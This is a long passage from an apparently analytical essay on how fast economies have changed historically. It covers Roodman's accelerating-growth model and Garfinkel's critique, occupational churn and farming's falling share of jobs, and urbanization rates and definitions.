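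Most of the actual figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulated histories. Starting from 2019, simulated output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. He doesn't believe output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that some neglected limit, such as energy or the time it takes to adopt inventions, must start to matter, and that the economy is less stable than its recent record suggests.

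*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) explains how technology can make growth accelerate. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skill and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling everything except technology doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to 4. If the economy then invests at the same rates, each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Output therefore quadruples in the first generation and grows ninefold in the next. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the society becomes.

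The industrial revolution was more abrupt than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower, so the fit is worse in the two periods that matter most for judging speed. When Roodman fitted the model only to data before each date, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. The predicted date of infinite output also moves later as data are added. Roodman's median was 2031 with data ending in 2000 and 2047 with data ending in 2019. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds similar instability. Extrapolating growth between 1300 and 1950 gives infinite output late in the twentieth century, while extrapolating growth between 500 and 1000 gives a date of about 2100.

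The most likely reason that acceleration stopped is that richer people began to have fewer children. In Kremer's table, annual world population growth rose from 0.25 percent in the sixteenth century to 2.0 percent in the 1960s, then fell. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, points out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the more plausible growth models imply this explanation. In these models, ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth needs an ever larger population, and growth accelerates only while extra output leads to more people. Jones built a model of this kind and found that population alone was not enough to explain the move to modern growth. The most important single factor in his simulations was a rise in the share of output that went to inventors, which he attributes to better institutions such as property rights.

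### Garfinkel's objections

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) asked whether evidence from before the industrial revolution supports a long acceleration, and concluded that very little of it does. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Other datasets provide less of a check than one would expect from their number. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Kremer took most of his figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and Maddison relied heavily on the same book for dates before 1500. Agreement among these series therefore mainly reflects their shared sources. Roodman's income figures are also weak because he assumed that income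 per head rose and fell with population between the few dates before 1500 for which he had estimates. As a result, his figures show income per head falling slightly after the Black Death, when historians think incomes in Europe rose.

Garfinkel then looked at evidence that doesn't depend on such guesses, especially counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, which archaeologists use as a rough guide to past population. These counts tend to show isolated bursts of growth at different times in different regions, often around when intensive farming began there. He judged the best-grounded series to be at least weakly in tension with a smooth acceleration, though he gave a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data can't be used to distinguish between the two views.

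The result also depends on the method. When Garfinkel regressed population growth on population using data up to 1700, his confidence interval for *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0, the value that would mean no acceleration. When he gave more weight to observations covering longer periods, *B* was above 0 for most end dates, but mainly because of a single observation, for 10,000 to 5000 BC.

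He doubts the mechanism too. Much growth before 1700 came from clearing land and spreading existing crops and animals, which takes little invention. Part of the surge after 1500 came from American potatoes and corn reaching the Old World, which could happen only once. He finds it at least as plausible that several things changed together over a few centuries around the industrial revolution. In the economic historian Robert Allen's version, expanding trade raised English wages, and labor-saving machines became worth inventing because labor was expensive and the coal to run them was cheap.

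Christiano replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use, but disagreed that discarding them favors sudden jumps. He argued that a model with three separate growth rates should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more parameters to adjust, and that growth increased gradually in the centuries after 1500, where the data are best. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would also look gradual. He added that even the data after 1500 are weak, since as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent.

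Their exchange also shows how much the evidence for early acceleration depends on the population estimate for AD 1. Christiano noted that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. Nobody believes that, so growth must have sped up at some point in between. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a believable increase of about a hundredfold over the earlier period, and the evidence for acceleration before 1500 disappears.

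Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, when any value above 0 produces accelerating growth and, eventually, infinite output. This point is strong, because Garfinkel's interval rules out 1 but includes most of the values between 0 and Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. The interval is also too wide to support Roodman. Roodman added that saying one curve fits better than another means little without specifying how the errors behave, which hardly anyone in this literature has done. He conceded that acceleration may well have come in episodes, since his own model had failed to reproduce the nineteenth century. But he argued that episodes do not make another acceleration less likely, because Hanson's model is built from episodes and leads to even faster growth.

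The data are good enough to show that growth rates rose between eras, but not to establish the exact rate in early ones. In Christiano's list, output doubled between AD 1 and 1000, which is growth of 0.07 percent a year. If the true starting figure was twice as high, output didn't grow at all over that millennium. But to match the growth rate since 2000, output would have had to double more than 50 times, a rise of several thousand trillionfold. No error in ancient population figures could be large enough to hide that.

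The world totals do not establish when output growth accelerated or how sharply. Roodman uses an error range of 25 percent either way for 1700. An error of that size would change estimated average growth from 1700 to 1820 by almost 0.2 percentage points a year, when population, on Kremer's figures, was growing by only about 0.4 percent a year. The totals are therefore compatible with both a sudden break late in the eighteenth century and a gradual climb from 1500.

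## How quickly people change their kind of work

Counting what people do for a living avoids several problems with output figures. A census taker doesn't need a price index to record that a man who used to plow now works in a foundry, so the falling price of light or tractors can't distort the result. Each worker also counts equally, whereas national income gives more weight to people who earn more.

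Kuznets listed rapid structural change among the six characteristics of modern growth. He thought it mattered in its own right because work largely determines how people live, so a way of life declines along with the occupation that supports it. He noted that farming's share of workers had taken centuries to fall to half in any sizable country. He therefore called a further drop of 30 to 40 percentage points within a century "strikingly fast". In Belgium, the share fell from 51 percent in 1846 to 12.5 percent in 1947.

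Income growth is a poor guide to how quickly people move between sectors. Output per worker can rise because each sector becomes more productive, or because workers move to sectors where output per worker is already higher. Kohsaka (2026), in *China Meets Global De-Industrialization*, separates the two effects for Japan between 1953 and 1970, a boom known for drawing people out of the countryside. Movement between sectors accounted for 29 percent of the growth in output per worker, and growth within sectors for the other 71 percent.

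### Farming's share of employment

Most long-run comparisons of farm employment use two collections of data. *Growth and Structural Transformation* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2013) compiles series for ten countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea, over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre, a Dutch research group, compiled employment in ten sectors for 42 economies, including China, from about 1950. Our World in Data's *Share of agriculture in total employment* combines the two. Neither collection covers the Soviet Union.

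The table's British figures come from reconstructions by economic historians, and the American ones come from Deming and colleagues. The rest come from official censuses and labor statistics, because these have observations closer to the dates of the episodes. The last column shows how long farming's share took to fall from about 50 to 25 percent, even where part of that fall happened outside the episode.

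| Episode | Years measured | Farming's share of workers | Points lost per decade | Years from about 50 to 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1759–1851 | 37% to 24% | 1.4 | 140 or more |
| United States | 1880–1970 | 41% to 3% | 4.2 | about 45 |
| Soviet Union | 1928–1940 | 80% to 54% | 22 | 20 to 25 |
| Japan | 1950–1970 | 49% to 19% | 15 | 15 |
| South Korea | 1963–1996 | 63% to 11% | 16 | 15 |
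| China | 1978–2012 | 71% to 34% | 11 | 17 |
| Russia | 1990–1999 | 13% to 14% | none | complete before 1989 |

Farming's share of workers in the United States fell at about the pace that Kuznets found striking. In South Korea it fell 52 percentage points in 33 years, nearly four times as fast. It fell faster still in the Soviet Union, though the official figures may exaggerate the fall. Western estimates put it at about 20 points, from 71 to 51 percent, or 17 points a decade.

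Percentage points per decade are an unfair measure for countries that started with few farmers. Only 37 percent of workers in Britain were farmers in 1759, and only 13 percent in Russia in 1990. Measuring how long the share of farmers took to fall from 50 to 25 percent compares countries over the same range. By this measure, Japan, South Korea and China changed about three times as fast as the United States.

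The finding that Japan halved its share of workers in farming in 15 years depends on the starting date, as its income growth does. The share had already fallen to 50 percent by 1930 and 44 percent by 1940, then rose again when bombing and defeat sent people back to farming. Measured from 1930, the halving took 35 years. Kohsaka describes South Korea's path as a compressed version of Japan's, which fits 35 years better than 15.

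China's shift out of farming, which Kohsaka calls prolonged, may look slow because of the way officials count farmers. Many villagers counted as farmers spent much of the year in workshops or on building sites. *Growth and Structural Transformation in China* (2008), by Loren Brandt, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Xiaodong Zhu, adjusts for this and puts the farm share of employment at about a third by 2004, when the official figure was 47 percent. On this estimate, the share fell by about 14 percentage points a decade, close to the pace in Japan and South Korea.

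### Who counts as a farm worker

Part-time work also makes it hard to measure how quickly people change occupations. A census usually records one main occupation, but by 1970 only about one in six Japanese farm households lived from farming alone. Many men had taken factory jobs and still planted rice at weekends. In the statistics, such a man leaves farming all at once, when he first reports factory work as his main occupation, although the change may have taken him ten years.

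Family labor is even harder to count. Wives and children worked unpaid on most farms, and whether they were counted as workers varies by country and decade. Kuznets used figures that put 53.5 percent of the American labor force in farming in 1870, while Deming and colleagues give 41 percent for 1880. Farming's share of the labor force fell between those years, but Deming and colleagues also exclude people under 18 or over 64, many of whom worked on family farms.

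Herrendorf and colleagues measure labor in hours worked where they can, and in number of workers otherwise. They warn that counting workers can misstate how much labor a sector uses, because hours and skills differ between sectors and those differences change as a country develops. They also keep only one observation per decade, so a halving time of 15 years could easily be wrong by several years.

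Farming's share of output would not be a good substitute for its share of workers. Historically, in today's rich countries, the output share was generally lower because the average farm worker produced less than other workers. The two shares can also change by different amounts. Herrendorf and colleagues cite Kuznets's finding that in the early United States, services gained a considerable share of workers while their share of output hardly changed.

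Britain had no census of occupations before the nineteenth century, so historians at the Cambridge Group for the History of Population and Social Structure use wills and probate inventories, which list a dead person's goods and often give an occupation. Poor people left few of these documents. By comparing the documents with parish registers, the historians found that farmers were 20 times as likely as laborers to leave one (Campop 2024, the group's website). A parish with 100 documents from farmers and 100 from laborers therefore had about 20 laborers for every farmer. The historians apply such weights to the whole collection.

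Two studies suggest that Britain moved out of farming very slowly, and that much of the shift came before the conventional dates of the industrial revolution. According to the Economic History Society's *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911*, the share of men in farming fell steadily from 1601 to 1911, except between about 1730 and 1801. So farming kept its share of the male workforce while inventors were introducing the spinning jenny and Watt's engine. Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2013), in *When did Britain industrialise*, estimate that farming's share was still declining in the late eighteenth century, but agree that much of the shift came earlier. They estimate that industry and services already employed 40 percent of workers in 1381 and that a further large shift took place between 1522 and 1700.

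Farming's share of jobs also can't measure change in an economy where the move out of farming is mostly over. In Russia, that share hardly changed in the 1990s, but industry fell from about 30 to 22 percent of jobs, while trade and catering rose from about 8 to 15 percent.

### Occupational churn and the dissimilarity index

Deming and colleagues therefore measure change across all kinds of work. They divide jobs into groups, take the change in each group's share over a period, ignore the sign and add up the results:

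churn = Σ |share at the end − share at the start|

The Σ means a sum over all the groups. Every point that one group loses, some other group gains, so churn counts each shift twice. Halving it gives the dissimilarity index:

*D* = churn / 2

*D* is the smallest share of workers who would have to change group to restore the earlier mix.

For example, the share of American workers in sales fell by 1.7 points between 2012 and 2022, from 10.8 to 9.1 percent, while the share in business occupations rose by 1.4 points, from 4.4 to 5.8 percent. Because shares add up to 100, the share in all other occupations rose by 0.3 points, from 84.8 to 85.1 percent. If those were the only three groups, churn would be 1.7 + 1.4 + 0.3 = 3.4 points and *D* would be half that, 1.7 percent, which means that 17 workers in every thousand would have to change group to restore the job mix of 2012.

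The measured change depends heavily on how finely jobs are grouped. If sales and business were one group, its share would fall only from 15.2 to 14.9 percent. Churn would then be 0.6 points and *D* 0.3 percent, less than a fifth of what they are when the two groups are counted separately, even though the same people did the same work. Merging groups can only lower churn or leave it unchanged, so two figures are comparable only if they use the same groups.

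### The American record since 1880

Deming and colleagues used 20 groups of occupations, broad enough to match the job titles of 1880 with modern ones. They took their data from the census up to 2000 and then from the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey.

They found that the most volatile period was 1940 to 1970. Farming's decline alone added at least 26 points to churn over those three decades, but farming had been shrinking at about the same pace in the late nineteenth century. The mid-century decades stand out because many other kinds of work were changing too. Transportation jobs fell from 15 to 8 percent of employment as cars and trucks displaced railroads, while construction, repair, professional and clerical work grew quickly.

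The period from 1880 to 1900 was also more volatile than any decade of the computer age. This comparison is less certain because fire destroyed most of the 1890 census records, so Deming and colleagues had to treat the twenty years as a single interval. They acknowledge that this may exaggerate the pace, since more change can accumulate in twenty years than in ten.

The calmest years were 1990 to 2017. The 1990s and the 2010s up to 2019 were among the least volatile periods in the whole series, even though many people at the time expected automation to transform work. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2017), a widely cited paper, estimated that nearly half of American jobs were at high risk of computerization. Blue-collar work was still declining about as fast as farming had. It made up about 40 percent of employment until 1960, then lost about 4 points a decade, reaching 20 percent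 by 2010. Professional jobs grew from less than 10 percent of employment in 1880 to about 45 percent in 2024.

Change appears to have sped up after 2019. Between 2010 and 2022, churn was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and a separate monthly survey gives a slightly higher figure for 2010 to 2024. Several shifts contributed:

- Jobs with low and middling pay each lost about 2 points of employment between 2016 and 2022, while highly paid jobs gained more than 4. In the 2000s, by contrast, jobs had grown at both the bottom and the top.
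- Low-paid service work, such as cleaning and food preparation, stopped growing in the early 2010s.
- Science, technology and engineering jobs rose from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024, mostly through growth in computer occupations.
- Retail sales fell from 7.5 to 5.7 percent of employment between 2013 and 2023. Deming and colleagues think the likely cause is online shopping, including the use of predictive AI to recommend products and manage stock.

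Part of the increase comes from using a longer interval. The low figures cover nine years, from 2010 to 2019, while the high ones cover 12 and 14. At an unchanged pace, three more years could add only about a third, which seems too little to lift one of the lowest readings on record above every other since the 1970s, so the pace probably did increase somewhat. The increase may not last, because the pandemic emptied restaurants and hair salons, and their workforces had only partly recovered by 2024. Economists have since used the dissimilarity index to look for effects of ChatGPT, which appeared too late to explain most of these shifts.

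### A longer count with finer groups

In *False Alarmism* (2017), Robert Atkinson and John Wu had reached a similar conclusion about the recent calm. They went back to 1850 and used individual occupations, such as elevator operator or telegraph operator, instead of 20 broad groups. Their paper was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that wants technological change to go faster.

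Their main measure also differs from churn in a way that matters for the nineteenth century. For each occupation they calculated how many jobs it would have had if it had grown as fast as employment overall. They summed the gaps between those numbers and the actual ones and divided by the number of jobs at the start of the decade. If total employment grows by a fraction *G*, this works out as:

ITIF's rate = (1 + *G*) × churn

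A fast-growing workforce raises the rate even if each occupation's share of it changes no faster. Atkinson and Wu report a rate of 60 percent for the 1850s and workforce growth of more than 40 percent in every decade of that century. Dividing 60 by 1.4 to adjust for this growth gives churn of at most about 43 points.

They ran the count twice, once with the census's 1950 list of occupations and once with its 2010 list. The 2010 list divides modern work more finely, but they could apply it only from 1950 onward.

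| Period | ITIF's rate, 1950 list | ITIF's rate, 2010 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1850s and 1860s | over 50% | – |
| 1880–1900 | 22% | – |
| 1960s | over 25% | 46% |
| 1980s and 1990s | around 20% each | – |
| 2000s | 14% | 18% |
| 2010–2015 | 6% | 10% |

The 1950 list probably understates recent change because it puts newer jobs into older categories. But the 2010 list also shows a steep decline since the 1960s. The last row covers only half a decade, which is too short to show that churn had reached a record low. The figure for the 2000s is better evidence that churn has been low, and it is surprisingly low for a decade with a severe recession and a surge of Chinese imports that badly damaged some manufacturing towns.

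The high figures for the 1850s and 1860s are the least reliable. Atkinson and Wu found that in the 1860s, after allowing for overall job growth, the number of farm laborers rose by 186 percent while the number of farm owners and tenants fell by 36 percent. Deming and colleagues group farmers with farm laborers, so they would count most of this as no change. Much of it may not have been a change of work, because the censuses of 1850 and 1860 gave no occupations for enslaved people. Many of the farm laborers who were newly counted in 1870 had already been working in the same fields.

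Atkinson and Wu also made a separate count of jobs lost in occupations where total employment fell, which is closer to what most people fear. These losses were very low between 1850 and 1880, when the main measure was highest, because the country was growing so fast that an occupation could keep all its workers even as its share of jobs fell. Losses peaked in the 1940s at almost 9 percent of jobs, averaged 5.9 percent a decade over the twentieth century, and fell to 4.1 percent in the 2000s. The decades from 1850 to 1880 were therefore either the most disruptive in American history or among the least, depending on whether a fall in an occupation's share of jobs counts as disruption when its total employment doesn't fall.

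Occupational churn later fell partly because the move out of farming ended. Changes in farm occupations made up a third of all churn in the 1900s and less than 3 percent since the 1970s. Low churn today therefore does not mean that American workers have become less adaptable, since earlier generations had already made the largest move.

Counts of occupations miss changes in the work people do within their jobs. A secretary who switched from a typewriter to a computer stayed in the same group, though she had to relearn much of her work. The counts also miss new specialties that fall within old groups. David Autor and colleagues, in *New Frontiers* (2024), traced the job titles that census staff had added since 1940 and found that most Americans now work in jobs that didn't exist then. Counts can also overstate change when firms change job titles but not the work. Deming and colleagues suspect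 that some of the growth in management jobs came from firms calling office supervisors managers.

Churn also counts all moves between groups equally. A farmhand who left Mississippi for a Chicago steel mill adds as much to it as a sales clerk who became an analyst in the same building. Deming and colleagues give this as a reason to think their method understates how disruptive the late nineteenth century was, since most jobs outside farming were in towns and people had to move there to get them.

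### Changing shares without changing jobs

An occupation's share of employment can fall even if nobody leaves it. ITIF found that the number of American farm workers rose by 14 percent between 1880 and 1900, even as their share of employment fell. According to Our World in Data's *Structural transformation*, the number didn't peak until around 1911. The share fell because other work was growing faster, and immigrants and young people who had never farmed in America did much of that work.

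Farming's share of the workforce can also fall as farmers retire and young people choose other work. Suppose careers last 40 years, the workforce stays the same size and half of all workers farm. Each year one worker in 40 retires and a young worker joins the workforce. Retiring farmers make up 1.25 percent of the workforce. If a quarter of the newcomers become farmers, they replace only half of those who retire, so farming's share falls by about 0.6 percentage points a year. After 40 years it has halved without anyone changing jobs. If no newcomers become farmers, it halves in 20 years.

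Studies that follow people born in the same years suggest that new generations replacing older ones account for about half of the real movement between kinds of work. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, attribute nearly half of the worldwide decline in farm employment to new generations entering work. Schoellman and Hobijn (2017), in *Structural Transformation by Cohort*, attribute more than half of the shift among sectors in 47 countries to this replacement. Of the shifts that people made during their working lives, half happened by age 30 and most by 40. The proportions vary by country, however. In Brazil, unlike in Indonesia, most of the decline in farm employment came from workers of every generation leaving farming, according to VoxDev's *Human capital growth*.

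Even in the market economies that changed fastest, few older farmers may have had to take up other work. The number of farm workers fell by about a third in Japan between 1950 and 1965, and by about a quarter in South Korea between 1970 and 1985. If careers last 40 years and workers are evenly spread by age, retirement alone removes three-eighths of a workforce in 15 years. Some farmers did leave in mid-career, but young people who stayed behind could take their places. Growth in the rest of the workforce lowered farming's share further. In the Soviet Union, retirement would have removed only about 30 percent of farm workers in 12 years, so it could have produced a fall of that size only if very few young villagers had taken up farming. In fact, millions of adults left as the state forced peasants into collective farms and deported many of those who resisted.

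Some people who leave farming also stop working, at least as statisticians define it. Ohnsorge, Rogerson and Xie (2026), in *Structural Change and Jobless Development*, find that the proportion of people in employment falls substantially in the early part of development. In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 80 work, 40 of them on farms. A generation later, 60 work, 15 of them on farms. Farming's share of employment has halved from 50 to 25 percent, as in the usual account of industrialization. But there are 25 fewer farm workers and only 5 more people in other jobs, so 20 fewer people are counted as employed. Some of those 20 may be in school or retired, and others may do uncounted, unpaid work at home, much as they did on the farm.

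## How quickly people move to cities

The share of people living in towns and cities covers the whole population, while figures on jobs leave out children, pensioners and everyone else who doesn't work for pay. A family that leaves a village for a city usually changes its house, neighbors and school along with its work, so a rising urban share reflects changes in how people live that income can miss. Historians can also use ruins, walls and tax rolls to estimate the size of cities in centuries when nobody measured output.

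The early estimates are very rough. The United Nations' *Patterns of Urban and Rural Population Growth* (1980) started from a list of the large cities known through history. It then estimated the number and size of smaller towns with a rank-size rule, which in its simplest form gives a country's second city half the population of its largest and the third city a third. It estimated that 4 to 6 percent of people lived in places of 5,000 or more from AD 100 to 1800, and that the share then rose to 13 percent by 1900 and 20.5 percent by 1925.

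A rival series puts the urban share of the population at 10 percent around the birth of Christ and 13.5 percent in 1000, both higher than its figure for 1850. In the United Nations' *Orders of magnitude of the world's urban population in history* (1976), John Grauman called this possible but seriously doubted it. Even for 1800, published estimates range from 2.5 percent, in *Rural-Urban Migration, Urbanization, and Economic Development*, to more than 6 percent, partly because they use different minimum sizes for a town. The long series support the broad claim that mass urbanization happened in the past two centuries, but they don't support comparisons between early centuries.

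### Urbanization and urban growth

Urbanization is a rise in the share of people living in urban areas, while urban growth is a rise in their number. If a country's cities and villages both double in population, the country has urban growth but no urbanization. The National Academies' *Cities Transformed* warns that the terms are easily confused, especially since "rate of urbanization" can mean either the percentage growth of the urban share or its change in percentage points.

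Let *U* be the urban share, *u* the growth rate of the urban population and *r* the growth rate of the rural population. The total population grows at the weighted average of the two rates, *Uu* + (1 − *U*)*r*. The urban share grows at the urban rate minus the total rate:

*u* − [*Uu* + (1 − *U*)*r*] = (1 − *U*)(*u* − *r*)

Multiplying by *U* converts this growth rate into the change in the share itself:

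yearly change in *U* = *U*(1 − *U*)(*u* − *r*)

Suppose the urban population grows 4 percentage points a year faster than the rural population.

| Urban share | Points gained per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.36 |

If the urban population outgrows the rural population by the same margin in two countries, the urban share rises nearly three times as fast, in percentage points, in a country that is 50 percent urban as in one that is 10 percent urban. Measuring urbanization in percentage points per year therefore makes countries that are about half urban seem to be urbanizing faster than they are.

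According to MIT's *Urbanization and the Rural Population*, the urban share of Europe's population, excluding Russia, rose from 18.9 percent in 1850 to 29.3 percent in 1880 and 37.9 percent in 1900. The share rose faster after 1880, by 4.3 percentage points a decade compared with 3.5 before, although the gap between urban and rural growth rates stayed at about 1.9 percentage points a year.

To get the growth difference from two urban shares *n* years apart, divide urban people by rural people at each date and compare the ratios:

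*u* − *r* = (1/*n*) × ln(ratio at the end ÷ ratio at the start)

Japan had 1.01 city dwellers for each rural resident in 1950 and 3.01 in 1975. The ratio grew by a factor of 2.99, whose natural logarithm is 1.095. Dividing that by 25 years gives an average growth rate of 4.4 percent a year.

### Urban shares in the seven episodes

No single source covers all seven episodes. The British figures come from Jan de Vries's *European Urbanization, 1500–1800* (1984), which counts towns of at least 10,000 people in England and Wales. The American and Soviet figures come from censuses, and Japan's from the United Nations study of 1980. The rest come from the 2018 edition of the United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects*.

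| Episode | Years measured | Urban share | Points gained per decade | Urban growth minus rural growth, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1750–1850 | 17% to 41% | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| United States | 1880–1970 | 28% to 74% | 5.0 | 2.2% |
| Soviet Union | 1926–1939 | 18% to 33% | 12 | 6.7% |
| Japan | 1950–1975 | 50% to 75% | 10 | 4.4% |
| South Korea | 1960–1995 | 28% to 78% | 14 | 6.4% |
| China | 1980–2010 | 19% to 49% | 10 | 4.6% |
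| Russia | 1990–2000 | 73% to 73% | 0 | 0 |

South Korea's urban share rose fastest in percentage points, but the gap between urban and rural growth rates was slightly larger in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union gained fewer points because it started with such a small urban share. If that share had started at 50 percent, the same growth gap of 6.7 percent a year would have raised it by about 1.7 points a year at first, instead of about 1.

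The Soviet lead is uncertain, however. The urban population rose from 26 million to 56 million in 12 years, and Frank Lorimer, in *The Population of the Soviet Union* (1946), attributed about a fifth of the increase to villages that officials had reclassified as towns. Without those places, the growth difference falls to about 5.4 percent a year. The famine of 1932 and 1933 also raised the urban share a little, because most of the millions who died were villagers. South Korea's figure includes reclassified places too, so the two countries are too close to rank with confidence.

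The growth difference is also biased, because it tends to shrink as a country urbanizes. Across 110 countries, the United Nations found that it averaged 3.9 percent a year where less than a quarter of people were urban at the start, and 2.8 percent where between half and three-quarters were. As cities grow, there are fewer villagers who could still move for each person already in a city. Japan's difference of 4.4 percent, starting from an urban share of 50 percent, is therefore more unusual than China's 4.6 percent, starting from 19 percent.

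Britain urbanized late compared with its move out of farming, much of which happened before 1760. Its urban share rose by less than 4 percentage points from 1750 to 1800, when much industry was still in villages, and by more than 20 from 1800 to 1850. In the later period its growth difference was 2.0 percent a year, close to the American figure. In Russia in the 1990s, the urban share did not change while income collapsed. The number of city dwellers fell early in the decade, partly because officials returned small urban settlements to village status.

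### Preston's comparison

In *Urban Growth in Developing Countries* (1979), the American demographer Samuel Preston disputed the belief, held by many planners by the 1970s, that poor countries were urbanizing at an unprecedented pace. Between 1950 and 1975, the urban share of the population in developing countries rose from 16.7 to 28.0 percent. In the countries that are now rich, it had risen from 17.2 to 26.1 percent between 1875 and 1900. The two groups started from almost the same share, so it is fair to compare their increases in percentage points.

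Taken at face value, the figures show that the developing countries urbanized about a quarter faster than the rich ones. The United Nations, which published the same comparison in 1980, judged the gap to be well within the margin of error. The 1980 study put China's urban share in 1975 at 23 percent, but the 2018 edition of the United Nations figures puts it at 17 percent. Using the later figures for China reduces the developing countries' gain from 11.3 points to a little over 9, compared with 8.9 for the rich countries.

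The National Academies repeated the test over longer periods. The average gain was 0.39 points a year in today's high-income countries between 1875 and 1925, and 0.46 points in 17 low- and middle-income countries between 1950 and 2000. Giving larger countries more weight changed the averages to 0.43 for the high-income countries and 0.42 for the others. So Preston's conclusion doesn't depend on his choice of 25 years.

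These averages cover very different countries, and some urbanized much faster. In points per decade, South Korea moved about three times as fast as either group. Developing countries as a whole had also sped up greatly compared with their own past, to roughly the pace that rich countries had reached 75 years earlier. Bairoch (1983), an economic historian at the University of Geneva, estimated that the urban population of the Third World grew by 2.2 percent a year from 1910 to the Second World War, while the total population grew by 0.9 percent. From 1950 to 1980 the rates were 4.6 and 2.2 percent. The difference between urban and total growth implies that the urban share rose by about 1.3 percent a year in the earlier period and 2.4 percent in the later one.

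### Births in cities and the demand for housing

Preston's finding seems hard to reconcile with the growth in the number of people living in cities. Between 1950 and 1975 the urban population of developing countries grew by 188 percent, from 275 million to nearly 800 million. The urban population of the rich countries had only doubled between 1875 and 1900, from 75 million to 150 million.

The explanation is that total population was growing much faster in the developing countries. When births exceed deaths by the same percentage in cities and villages, both grow, but the urban share stays the same. For example, a country might have 20 million people in cities and 80 million in villages, with 400,000 villagers moving to a city each year.

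| Excess of births over deaths | City population grows by | Village population grows by | Urban share rises by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year everywhere | 2.5% | 0% | 0.4 points |
| 2.5% a year everywhere | 4.5% | 2.0% | 0.4 points |

The two countries urbanize at the same speed, but the second country's cities grow nearly twice as fast. More than half of the new residents of those cities are babies born to people who already live in them.

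The real averages are close to these. The United Nations compared censuses from 29 developing and 20 developed countries, mostly from the 1960s and early 1970s, and found that urban populations grew 4.3 percent a year in the developing group and 2.5 percent in the developed one. About 84 percent of that gap came from a greater excess of births over deaths in the cities of developing countries. Migration, counted together with the reclassification of rural places as urban, added 1.8 percent a year to the cities of developing countries and 1.5 percent to those of developed ones. On average, births in cities accounted for about 61 percent of urban growth in developing countries.

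The method estimates migration indirectly, by calculating how many people in each age group at one census should still be alive at the next and counting any excess in the cities as migrants. A child born to migrants after they arrive may count as urban natural increase, even though the child would have been born in a village if the parents had stayed there. The 61 percent therefore reflects the sources of growth at the time, not how large the cities would have become if migration had stopped decades earlier. The National Academies cite later research that again put the migrant share at about 40 percent in a typical developing country. China was the outlier in the 1980s, when migration and reclassification accounted for 72 percent of its urban growth.

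Nineteenth-century cities had higher death rates than the countryside, so they probably depended more on migrants than cities did after 1950. To raise the urban share by the same amount, more people had to move in for each existing resident. If so, a measure based on the number of people who moved would make the rich countries' transition look somewhat faster than the one after 1950.

Urban growth, not urbanization, determines how much housing and sanitation a city has to add. At the pace of 1950 to 1975, the urban population of developing countries doubled in about 16 years, compared with 25 years in the rich countries after 1875. To keep conditions from getting worse, a typical city had to build as many homes, drains and water pipes in 16 years as in its entire previous history. Preventing migration would have reduced the amount it had to build by less than half.

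These cities may not have had enough work for their people. Bairoch thought that no economic development could explain or justify their growth. In 1900, about 27 percent of people in the now-rich countries lived in cities and about 22 percent of workers were in industry. In tropical South America in 1970, according to the United Nations, 56 percent of people lived in cities but only 20 percent of workers were in industry. The study suggested that the early industrializers might be the exception, since cities before them had mainly been centers of government and trade. Either way, a rising urban share was weaker evidence of industrialization after 1950 than in the nineteenth century.

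### The 2025 change of definition

Until recently, the United Nations relied on each country's own definition of "urban". Some governments set a minimum population, some require paved streets or piped water, and others designate certain districts as urban. A boundary change can then look like mass migration. In Japan's census, the share of people living in cities rose from 37 percent in 1950 to 56 percent in 1955, largely because the government had merged villages into neighboring cities. The United Nations figure of 50 percent for 1950 smooths out this jump.

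The United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025) adds a method that applies the same rules everywhere. It uses satellite images of buildings to help spread census totals over a grid of one-kilometer squares. A city is a cluster of adjoining squares with at least 1,500 people each and at least 50,000 in total. Towns and semi-dense areas, which include many suburbs, have at least 300 people per square kilometer and 5,000 in total. The method counts all other areas as rural.

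By this method, 81 percent of the world's people live in cities and towns, compared with 58 percent by national definitions (EnviroNews Nigeria, *Global urban population far higher than reported, UN data show*). Cities alone hold 45 percent, according to the United Nations' summary of the results (2025). The gap is widest in places such as India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, where governments often count only the cities as urban. In Europe and the Americas, the new figures tend to be slightly lower than the national ones.

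The definition of a city changes the measured speed as well as the level. The United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives the share of people in cities as 20 percent in 1950 and 45 percent in 2025. Including dense towns raises the share to 43 percent in 1950 and 58 percent in 2025. The 58 percent matches the figure from national definitions only by coincidence. Counting dense towns also halves the measured speed, from a growth difference of 1.6 percent a year to 0.8 percent.

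In 1950 the US Census Bureau began to count densely settled suburbs outside city limits as urban. It published figures under both the old and new definitions for the same years, so comparing them shows how the change affected the measured urban population.

| Urban share of the United States | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 | Growth difference, 1950–1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
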